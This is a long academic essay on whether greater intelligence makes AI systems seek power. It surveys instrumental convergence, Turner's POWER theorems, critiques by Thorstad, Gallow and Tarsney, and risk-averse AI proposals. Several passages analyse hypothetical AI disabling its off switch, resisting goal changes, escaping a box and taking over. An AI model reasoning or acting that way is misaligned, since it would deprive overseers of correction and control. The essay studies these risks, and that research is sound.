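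Suppose that developers instead trained a system on thousands of different contests, such as auctions, negotiations and simulated wars. The system might learn habits that help in most of them, such as seizing resources early and keeping them from rivals, and it might keep these habits even where they no longer served any purpose. Evolution seems to have done something similar to people, who often want status even when it brings them no food or children. This is a conjecture about how training would generalise, but it is enough to put premise 3 in doubt. A more cautious version of the evolutionary argument would conclude only that AI systems won't have the drive *automatically*, and that whether they acquire it depends on how people make and train them.

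### Why intelligence and rivalry look connected

People may associate intelligence with ambition because of how human intelligence evolved. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, primates became intelligent largely because they had to deal with one another. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that finding food is rarely hard enough to explain how clever monkeys and apes are. Dealing with companions is harder, he argued, because they have plans of their own and change them in response to what others do. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later popularised the name "Machiavellian intelligence" for a version that emphasised deception and shifting alliances.

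If the hypothesis is right, rivalry helped to produce both intelligence and the motives to compete in primates. Finding the two together in primates therefore wouldn't show that intelligence causes ambition, and a machine that became intelligent by some other route wouldn't necessarily acquire those motives.

The hypothesis is still contested. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size across primate species better than measures of social life did. Octopuses are good at solving problems, though most live largely alone. Group life also rewards cooperation as well as rivalry, so the same history could make intelligence look connected to loyalty.

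### Intelligence and dominance among people

If intelligence brought a desire to dominate, one might expect more intelligent people to be noticeably more domineering. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), in which Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones combined 60,690 previously measured relations between personality and ability. Their *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023) lists the results for general mental ability, which IQ tests aim to measure. They corrected the correlations for the tests' unreliability. The last column gives the range in which they expect about 80% of the true correlations to fall across settings.

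| Trait | Samples | People | Corrected correlation with general mental ability | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 159 | 418,630 | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Ambition | 78 | 46,473 | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| Narcissism | 15 | 8,609 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| Machiavellianism | 17 | 3,247 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 375 | 329,621 | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 |
| Interest in ideas | 83 | 27,990 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 |

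The correlation between intelligence and dominance is real but very small. Differences in intelligence account for only about 1% of the differences in dominance. If we picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would also be more dominant about 53 or 54 times in 100, assuming both traits follow bell curves. Personality questionnaires also tend to measure dominance with questions about taking charge and influencing others, which is very different from wanting to subjugate them.

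Project Talent, a very large American study, supplied about 85% of the people in the dominance row. Stanek and Ones repeated their calculations without it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023). The average correlation for dominance barely changed, falling to 0.10, but the range widened to between −0.03 and 0.24. Compassion changed more, with its correlation with ability falling from 0.26 to −0.01, so the evidence that intelligent people are kinder comes almost entirely from Project Talent.

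Other researchers have studied the "dark triad", three traits that involve exploiting or looking down on others: psychopathy, which includes a lack of remorse and empathy; Machiavellianism, a cold readiness to manipulate people; and narcissism, a sense of superiority. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between these traits and general mental ability. The results supported neither the "evil genius" hypothesis that very intelligent people tend to be exploitative, nor the opposite idea that less intelligent people turn to manipulation to compensate.

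*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later meta-analysis of 143 studies, reached a similar conclusion. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.08 with psychopathy and 0.02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and neither positive correlation was statistically significant. The small negative correlation with psychopathy came mainly from impulsiveness and criminality. Superficial charm and a tendency to manipulate others were unrelated to intelligence.

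The evidence on Machiavellianism and narcissism is thin, at about 15 samples each. For psychopathy, the meta-analysis also pooled the original data from seven studies, with 966 people in all, and found a correlation with intelligence of −0.32, a stronger negative relationship than in the larger analysis. The difference may be an accident of which studies were available, or the larger analysis may have underestimated the effect, but neither explanation supports the evil genius hypothesis.

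### From people to other minds

These findings count against the idea that more intelligent people want power much more, but they are weak evidence about minds in general. A correlation among people only measures whether differences in intelligence go with differences in dominance, in a species where nearly everyone has a fair amount of both. Similarly, faster cats probably don't like meat any more than slower cats do, but we couldn't infer from this whether fast animals in general eat meat. We would have to look at other species, such as antelopes, which are fast and eat plants.

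Human minds also cover very little of the range of possible minds. Bostrom points out that someone who saw the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side might be unable to tell which was whose, even though the two seem utterly different to us. Findings about human minds may not extend to a mind with a different structure and history, or to one far more intelligent than any person.

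The correlation of 0.11 doesn't show what causes what, either. Intelligent children may get more chances to lead and come to enjoy leading. Pinker jokes that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence without the conquistador's desire to dominate. This is a fair reminder that intelligence doesn't require a conqueror's temperament, but it has a similar limitation as evidence. Boudry, who quotes the joke with approval, adds that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others tamper with their goals. Women also share much of their evolutionary history with the conquistadors, while a machine need not share any of it.

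### Having something at stake

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could have desires at all. Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to stay alive, so its own existence is always at stake for it. A homing torpedo steers towards a ship, but in his view the purpose belongs to the people who built and fired it. John Haugeland similarly wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. If only living things with needs can care about anything, a computer can't care about dominating us.

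Boudry's position is related but less sweeping. He says that AI wants "nothing much". He argues that all organisms' goals ultimately trace back to survival and reproduction, while a chess program's goal is confined to a single game. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate.

Jonas's argument depends mainly on what kind of thing a machine is, and little on how intelligent it is. A robot that had to find its own fuel and constantly rebuild its own body might come close to meeting his condition. But a creature's needs don't settle what it wants. Boudry retells a scene by the comic novelist Douglas Adams in which a cow-like animal, bred to want to be eaten, comes to the table and recommends parts of itself to the diners. The animal presumably needs food and air like any other, but what it wants most is to be eaten. The joke works because we can imagine a living thing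 whose desires directly oppose its own survival.

The usual reply is that a machine can have large effects without caring about anything. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an article on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, but he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A human player who suddenly lost all passion for the game would play badly, because human thinking relies on such feelings. Deep Blue played without passion, searching through possible moves for ones that would win, and some of its moves struck Kasparov as inspired.

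This reply shows that a system can pursue a goal effectively without desire, but not that machines will pursue dominance. Boudry can fairly point out that Deep Blue pursued victory relentlessly during a game and did nothing between games, even to protect itself. A system that ran a dam might pursue an electricity target in the same way, but its actions would affect an entire river valley. Farmers downstream could lose their water even if the system had nothing at stake.

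## Whether intelligence leads to power-seeking as a means

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. For example, a system that runs a dam might have a reason to take over more of the river valley. A good planner would probably notice that it would meet its electricity target more reliably if it controlled the tributaries, the power lines and the office that can overrule it.

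### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom named five things that would help across a wide range of final goals and situations: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Later writers often group these under the heading of power, since an agent can usually achieve more if it is alive, well resourced and well informed.

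In the 2019 Facebook debate, Russell illustrated the argument with a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Suppose a robot is sent to fetch coffee. There is a 5% chance that someone will turn it off on its way to the kitchen, and a 1% chance that tampering with its off switch will damage it. If the robot cares only about delivering the coffee, it will disable the switch, because that raises its chance of success from 95% to 99%. But if tampering also had a 10% chance of bringing an engineer who would take the robot away, it would do better to leave the switch alone. And a robot that cared even moderately about obeying people might accept the 95% chance of success.

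### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the thesis often run together.

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
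- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is mostly a claim about causes and effects. It has exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing, but it is hard to deny that money or knowledge would help with many projects. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis still needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He doubts that the existing accounts can support the dangerous version, including the natural account that promoting a goal means making it more probable.

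Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim, because it concerns what agents will do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent has to weigh the time and resources that getting power would take, the risk of failure, and what else it could do. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

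Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that agents can want power to different degrees. Many people want a pay rise, few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which often seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries. An AI system might similarly want some power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

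The usual argument for the third claim is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, whose goals differ from the goals people want them to have. Thorstad replies that small differences don't matter much. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow governments. A system would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that an amount it could achieve would outweigh that harm in its view.

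Russell imagines a machine that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already far from the best available, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that systems trained on human writing won't misread their instructions so crudely. It is weaker evidence of how they would act, because a system can describe a moral objection correctly and still give it little weight during a long task.

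Thorstad accepts that training sometimes produces the wrong goal. One simple agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and he points out that no known example comes close to a goal that would lead to catastrophe. His opponents could answer that even a moderate error can do a lot of damage in a much more capable system. The definition of intelligence can't settle this disagreement, which depends on how training works.

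### A measure of power

Alex Turner, who thought that the participants in the 2019 Facebook debate should have been asking how probable power-seeking is, tried to answer part of the question mathematically. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They ask what the best course of action looks like for most possible assignments of reward. Their measure of power is

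$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $s$ is the state the agent is in.
- $R$ is a reward function, which gives every state a number, and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.
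- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent collects, starting from $s$, if it acts in the best possible way for $R$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change the reward it gets there. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If an agent will earn 0.6 at every future step whatever it does, the formula gives 0.6. POWER is how well an agent could do after $s$, averaged over the goals it might have.

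Turner and colleagues then prove that states with more options tend to have more POWER. An agent's options are the patterns of future visits to states that it can choose from. An agent in shutdown has only one option, to stay there for ever. An agent in a room with a door to a second room can stay in either room or go back and forth. Because it can also stay where it is for ever, its options contain a copy of the first agent's, plus others. If rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and the room 2/3.

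According to the theorem, if the options in one state contain a copy of the options in another, then the first state has at least as much POWER for most permutations of reward, whatever the discount rate. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and swap the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many swaps give the first state more POWER as give the second state more. The same holds if we start from a probability distribution over reward functions. According to a companion result, under some further conditions, it is optimal for most permutations to take the action that leads to the larger set of options.

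The theorem doesn't cover every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that if an agent gets a reward only for being shut down, shutdown has the highest possible POWER for that agent.

### A small example

An agent has to choose between two actions. The first leads to shutdown, an absorbing state (one the agent can never leave). The second leads to a hub, where the agent must choose one of three other absorbing states, A, B or C, to move to. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

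In shutdown, the agent earns the same reward at every future step. The formula therefore gives the average value of a single random reward, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. At the hub, the agent can pick the best of three rewards. The largest of $n$ independent draws from this range averages $n/(n+1)$, so the POWER of the hub is 3/4.

To find the better action, let $R_0$ be the reward in shutdown, $R_h$ the reward for the one step spent at the hub, and $M$ the largest of the three rewards beyond it. Shutdown is worth $\gamma R_0/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and the hub is worth $\gamma R_h+\gamma^2 M/(1-\gamma)$. If we multiply both by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, we find that the hub is better when

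$$R_0<(1-\gamma)R_h+\gamma M$$

Since $R_0$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the average of the right-hand side, which is $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)+\tfrac34\gamma$, or $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\gamma$. With $\gamma=0$, the agent ignores everything after the next step and is equally likely to prefer either action. With $\gamma=0.9$, it prefers the hub with probability 0.725. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the probability approaches 3/4, because a very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, each of the four endings is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie beyond the hub.

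The result doesn't depend on rewards being uniform. Suppose the four endings have rewards of 9, 5, 3 and 1 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 9 in six. In the other 18, a sufficiently patient agent goes to the hub. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that agents concerned with long-run average reward tend to head for larger sets of possible endings.

This is a fair answer to the claim that people could expect machines to avoid shutdown only by projecting a survival instinct onto them. The agent has no instincts, yet it avoids shutdown three times in four. But the example contains no people, and it doesn't show whether A, B and C are any worse for humanity than shutdown.

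### Dreamland

Suppose the designers now replace shutdown with a quiet room, from which the agent can enter any of five harmless absorbing states, such as counting sheep forever or counting goats forever. The other branch still leads to the hub and its three endings.

| Choice | POWER of each branch | Probability that each is better, as $\gamma$ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown or the hub | 1/2 and 3/4 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
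| The quiet room or the hub | 5/6 and 3/4 | 5/8 and 3/8 |

There are now eight endings, and five of them are harmless. The designers have raised the probability that the agent retires quietly from 1/4 to 5/8 without learning anything about it.

This is a small version of an objection from Thorstad. He imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. Turner and colleagues' own theorem then implies that going in is the better choice under most permutations of reward.

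Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues then face a dilemma. If real agents would choose Dreamland, the danger is easy to remedy. If they wouldn't, presumably because they see little difference between counting sheep and counting goats, then we can learn little from the number of states on each side. That would also have been true when shutdown was a single state, since someone could just as well have drawn it as five.

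Russell could reply that his argument never relied on counting states. His robot can't deliver coffee by counting sheep or goats, so all five harmless endings are equally worthless to it, and having five is no more attractive than having one. It has the same reason to avoid the quiet room as to disable its off switch. This reply seems right, but it assumes that the agent wants something outside Dreamland. That may well be true of most machines people will build, because people usually want machines to do things in the world, but the theorem was supposed to hold without assumptions about what the agent wants.

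### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad also objects that we can't infer how a given agent behaves from facts about permuted goals. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most ways of swapping its values among outcomes would make it do something else.

The swaps would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Thorstad doubts this for agents that learn their values reasonably well. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have valued them the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more swaps that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal.

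Turner and colleagues could reply that we often don't know what an agent will want, so we can reasonably start by treating its possible goals evenhandedly. This is a good reply for someone who knows nothing about how the agent came to exist, but AI developers know a fair amount, however imperfectly, about the data and rewards they use. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that the danger ultimately depends on whether power would help with future systems' actual goals, which may not be typical of all possible goals. That difference could make the danger larger or smaller. Developers try to train systems to be considerate, but they also train them to complete difficult projects, for which money and computers tend to be useful.

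A theorem about perfect planners might not apply to real systems, which don't act in the best possible way and can't see everything around them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that many less perfect ways of making decisions lead to the same tendency. These methods are all retargetable, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices towards different outcomes. This makes the mathematics more relevant to real machines, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because the result still concerns what happens across many possible goals.

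Showing that agents would avoid shutdown also does not show that they would harm people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad argues that their results would help explain why people might be unable to switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try to do so.

### An agent with random desires

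Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires, and asks what we could predict about its choices.

If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds however the acts affect its survival or wealth, because for every set of desires that favours one act there is a mirror image that favours the other. With more than two acts, Sia can be more likely to prefer some than others, but Gallow shows that, under fairly general conditions, each of $n$ acts has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being preferred, or at least 25% when there are three.

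Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with only one possible result is more likely to be Sia's favourite, or least favourite, than an act with many possible results, whose good and bad features tend to average out. Gallow sees no reason to think that seizing resources or becoming more intelligent generally leaves less to chance. A system that redesigned its own mind might be much less sure what it would do next.

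The second bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of five days and has to decide each day whether to take that day's prize or wait. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it will pass up the first prize with probability 4/5, which is the chance that one of the four later prizes is better. This is the same effect as in the example with the hub. The two-act result doesn't contradict it, because waiting keeps four options open, and each alone has only an even chance of beating the first prize.

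Keeping more choices open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either end the game and stay alive or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. All else equal, Sia will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger. A future without humans might also offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for it to make.

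Sia's third bias is towards keeping its present desires. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that the biases don't on their own support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He stresses that Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to exterminate humanity.

Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results depend on sampling desires at random, just as some of the arguments he criticises do. Another problem with this assumption is that how much Sia, the agent in Gallow's model, likes one complete course of events tells us nothing about how much it likes another. By contrast, a robot that wants to deliver coffee likes a huge number of possible futures equally well, because the coffee arrives in all of them. Resources help such a robot by giving it more ways to reach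 the same result. An agent that cares about every detail of history separately has hardly any single result that resources could help it reach. Gallow may therefore be right about random desires without having shown much about the kinds of goals people give machines.

### Power that is hard to refuse

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends what he sees as the true part of the thesis. In his framework, an agent's position determines which prospects are available to it, and a prospect assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives more power than another if its set of prospects is larger, and he considers four ways to make this comparison precise. He asks what a randomly chosen goal would lead an agent to do, assuming that the selection process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences and doesn't produce complete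 indifference.

| The more powerful position offers | What an agent with a random goal will do |
|---|---|
| Every prospect that the weaker position offers, and others too | Choose it more often than not |
| Every prospect that the weaker one offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certainly choose it |
| The same as in the first row, but only after some outcomes change places | Choose it at least half the time |
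| The same as in the second row, but only after some outcomes change places | Choose it more often than not |

The first two rows don't count states, so they are less vulnerable to the Dreamland example. An agent that stays alive can usually choose to do nothing, so it has roughly the prospect it would have if it were destroyed, as well as others. Dreamland offers many prospects, but it lacks some that life outside offers, such as coffee in the kitchen, so neither row ranks Dreamland above life outside.

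Real choices rarely fit these rows neatly, because taking one path usually closes off options on another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, making the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

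An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 to it and one worth 0, expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. It prefers the first position because it wants protection against a disaster. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, expects 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second, so it prefers the second for the better chance of a rare success. We can't say which position an agent will seek without knowing which kind it is.

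This problem largely disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could get whatever it wants most, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of getting it. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise their expected success to find such power tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides. But if future AI agents live among many others that can resist them, as even the most powerful people do now, the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting their behaviour.

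Tarsney's result explains why sceptics can find so few agents trying to become billionaires or rob banks in ordinary cases, while the worried side still has a point about extreme ones. It makes it important to know how likely a takeover attempt would be to succeed, which we can't learn from a theorem about goals. He also assumes that agents have no special aversion to seizing power. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. But developers try to produce that aversion, so the two may not be equally likely in real systems.

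Power in his sense doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that whatever toppings one suggests, the others will accept. Each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can get its way only if the others can't stop it. An agent with no interest in rank might then seek dominance over others as a means to its goals.

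### Whether rational agents keep their goals

Gallow finds keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and choose between $a$ and $b$, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. Two of the three possible results are open to Sia if it keeps its desires, and it can pick the better one. If all three are equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

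Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. It only requires the agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals. They call this a timing problem because there is no moment at which dropping the goal is irrational. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

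A natural objection to the timing argument is that an agent decides whether to drop its goal while it still has the goal. If the coffee robot foresees that a new program will make it fetch tea, it can judge by its present standards that this future is worse because it has less coffee. According to one reply in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, since humans roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. If that is right, many systems might resist changes to their goals even if rationality permits them to accept those changes. The timing argument would still matter for a system that considers only its next step, because it has no reason to protect what it will want later.

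### Most goals and most plans

Some people who worry about AI think they can avoid questions about an agent's psychology. They imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve something extremely difficult, such as running a human brain at high speed on a computer. They argue that carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone, so the danger comes from the task rather than the agent.

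In January 2026, Turner replied that this argument differs from instrumental convergence because it generalises over successful plans, whereas the claim that most goals favour power generalises over goals. He argued that both depend on assumptions about how an AI selects what to do. The claim about goals requires an assumption about how a goal leads to choices. His own theorems include one, for example that the agent acts optimally. The claim about plans requires an assumption about which successful plans the AI would think of and accept, and drawing one at random is itself such an assumption.

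If 1,000 plans would work and 990 of them are dangerous, a system that picks a working plan at random will pick a dangerous one 99% of the time. A system that refuses to harm people will look for one of the other ten, and will sometimes fail at the task because it doesn't find one. How often it fails depends on the world, but its willingness to fail rather than harm people depends on its psychology. Turner was not arguing that advanced AI is safe. If no safe plan existed, attempting the task at all would be dangerous, and he left open the possibility that training hard for success tends to produce systems that choose dangerous plans.

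### The effect of greater intelligence

If instrumental convergence is real, more intelligence might strengthen it, because a better planner misses fewer useful means. *Instrumental convergence*, an explanatory article, compares this to chess, where two very strong programs are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way. The comparison is helpful but limited, because chess programs share the goal of winning, while the thesis is about agents with different goals.

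A better planner may also find ways to achieve a goal without power. For example, a good locksmith can get into a house quickly without threatening anyone, which a less skilled intruder might have to do. So we can't assume that the most intelligent way of achieving a goal involves the most control.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that seeking resources and technology would have smaller drawbacks for superintelligent agents than for us, so they would be more willing to do it. He answers that this assumes something about their desires, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. That is correct for drawbacks such as lost leisure or a guilty conscience, but whatever an agent wants, greater skill usually makes it less likely to fail at what it attempts, including a bid for power.

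This suggests a conditional answer. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models in training, also treats the thesis as conditional and concludes that the philosophical criticisms change what evidence researchers need but don't remove the concern. Greater intelligence could make a coffee robot much better at disabling its off switch unnoticed. Whether the robot would then take over the building or the city depends on how much that would improve its chance of delivering the coffee, and on whether it cares about anything else.

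## What makes a goal ambitious enough to reach for the planet

A robot that wants one cup of coffee has much less use for a planet than a robot that wants as much coffee as possible for as long as possible. The two could be equally intelligent, but the second has more strategic ambition. Strategic ambition has four features, each a matter of degree.

- Scope is how much of the world the goal concerns.
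- Time horizon is how far into the future the agent cares about results.
- A goal is hard to satisfy if the agent can nearly always use more resources to advance it.
- An agent plans around others if it predicts what they will do and chooses its own actions accordingly.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo lists six traits that make an agent goal-directed. Such an agent understands that it is part of the world, considers many possible plans, judges them by their outcomes, cares about effects that are distant in space and time, sticks to the plan it thinks best, and adapts when circumstances change. Caring about distant effects covers both scope and time horizon, while most of the other traits concern skill in pursuing a goal of any size. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), adds strategic awareness, which means knowing enough about the world to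 recognise ways to gain power and what that power could be used for.

### Five cases

| Case | Scope | Time horizon | Hard to satisfy? | Plans around others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony | The ground near each ant | Short | Grows while there is food | Reacts to rivals, probably without predicting them |
| Chess engine | One board | One game | No, checkmate ends it | Yes, within the game |
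| Conqueror | A continent or more | Decades | Yes | Yes |
| Gardener | One plot | Often decades | No | A little |
| Mathematician who wants every theorem proved | All of mathematics | Unlimited | Yes, there is always another theorem | Only if she needs something from them |

Argentine ants show how far something can spread without ambition. They have colonised several continents, and one supercolony runs along thousands of kilometres of European coast. But each ant responds to the food, scents and strangers it meets, and as far as anyone knows, no ant has a goal that concerns the coast.

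A goal that is hard to satisfy can involve much more of the world than its subject matter suggests. A mathematician can never finish proving theorems, but she threatens nobody because she needs only a pencil and a quiet office. A machine with the same goal might be dangerous if it could use computers to find proofs, because every extra computer would let it find more. People own the computers, so the machine would have a reason to account for people in its plans.

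If the gardener became far more intelligent, she would be much better at planning around other people. She could foresee which neighbour would object to her hedge and how the council would vote on the drains, and she might also realise that her roses depend on the climate. None of this gives her a reason to want a second garden. Scope, time horizon and difficulty of satisfaction are properties of her final goal, which her intelligence doesn't determine if the orthogonality thesis is right.

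Ngo gives a reason to expect some AI systems to become ambitious. Developers train systems on tasks much smaller than the world, so what the systems pursue outside training depends on how their goals generalise. Evolution hardly selected for caring about the next millennium, yet some people devote their lives to it. Similarly, a system that was always rewarded for gathering resources in small simulations might come to seek as many resources as possible. This is a real concern, but the ambition would come from how learning generalises, and a less intelligent system might generalise the same way.

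### Satiable goals and a gamble

A goal is satiable if, beyond some point, more resources add almost nothing. Hunger is an example, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses it as an analogy when proposing that developers satisfy an AI system's preferences when doing so takes little. A goal is insatiable if more always helps, like a miser's wish for gold.

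The difference matters most when an agent has to take a risk to get more resources. Suppose an agent has 1 unit. It can keep the unit or stake it on a gamble that yields a million units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

If the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, a 1% chance of success is worth taking. The gamble has an expected value of $0.01\times1{,}000{,}000=10{,}000$, compared with 1 for keeping what it has. The agent would accept any chance of success better than one in a million.

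Now suppose the agent values $x$ units at $1-e^{-x}$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Keeping its one unit is worth $1-e^{-1}$, or about 0.632. A million units are worth almost 1 and having none is worth 0, so a gamble that succeeds with probability $p$ is worth about $p$. The agent gambles only if its chance of success is above about 63%.

Finally, suppose the agent cares only about completing one task and already has a 99% chance of doing so by ordinary means with its single unit. Even if a million units made success certain, gambling would give it at most a probability $p$ of completing the task, so it would gamble only if $p$ were above 99%.

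| What the agent values | Value of keeping 1 unit | Value of the gamble | Chance it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, in proportion to their amount | 1 | $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ | More than 0.0001% |
| Resources, at $1-e^{-x}$ | 0.632 | $p$ | More than about 63% |
| A task that is already 99% sure | 0.99 | at most $p$ | More than 99% |

An agent's caution depends on how nearly satisfied it already is, so a ceiling on value is not enough to make it cautious. If $x$ units were worth $1-e^{-x/1000}$, the ceiling would still be 1, but a single unit would take the agent only about a thousandth of the way there, and it would gamble at any chance of success above about 0.1%.

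An insatiable agent can also be cautious. An agent that values every doubling of its resources equally always benefits from having more, but it will never risk ending up with nothing, because that would undo infinitely many doublings. If failure instead left it with half its resources, it would lose only one doubling, while success would gain it about twenty, so it would gamble whenever the chance of success was above about 5%.

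Some researchers want to build this kind of caution into AI systems. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined an AI in a box with an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe. If it tried and failed, it would be shut down. If it cooperated, it would get a small reward, such as a lollipop. An AI with values of the form $1-e^{-x}$ would stay in the box only if the lollipop were worth more than about 1.6 units, since $1-e^{-1.6}$ is about 0.8.

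Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, estimates how much people would have to offer an AI to cooperate instead of trying to take over. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. But if it had the same chance and valued $w$ dollars at $1-e^{-0.01w}$, about $394 would be enough, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay. This AI would value $394 almost as much as the universe, so it would choose whichever it was more likely to get.

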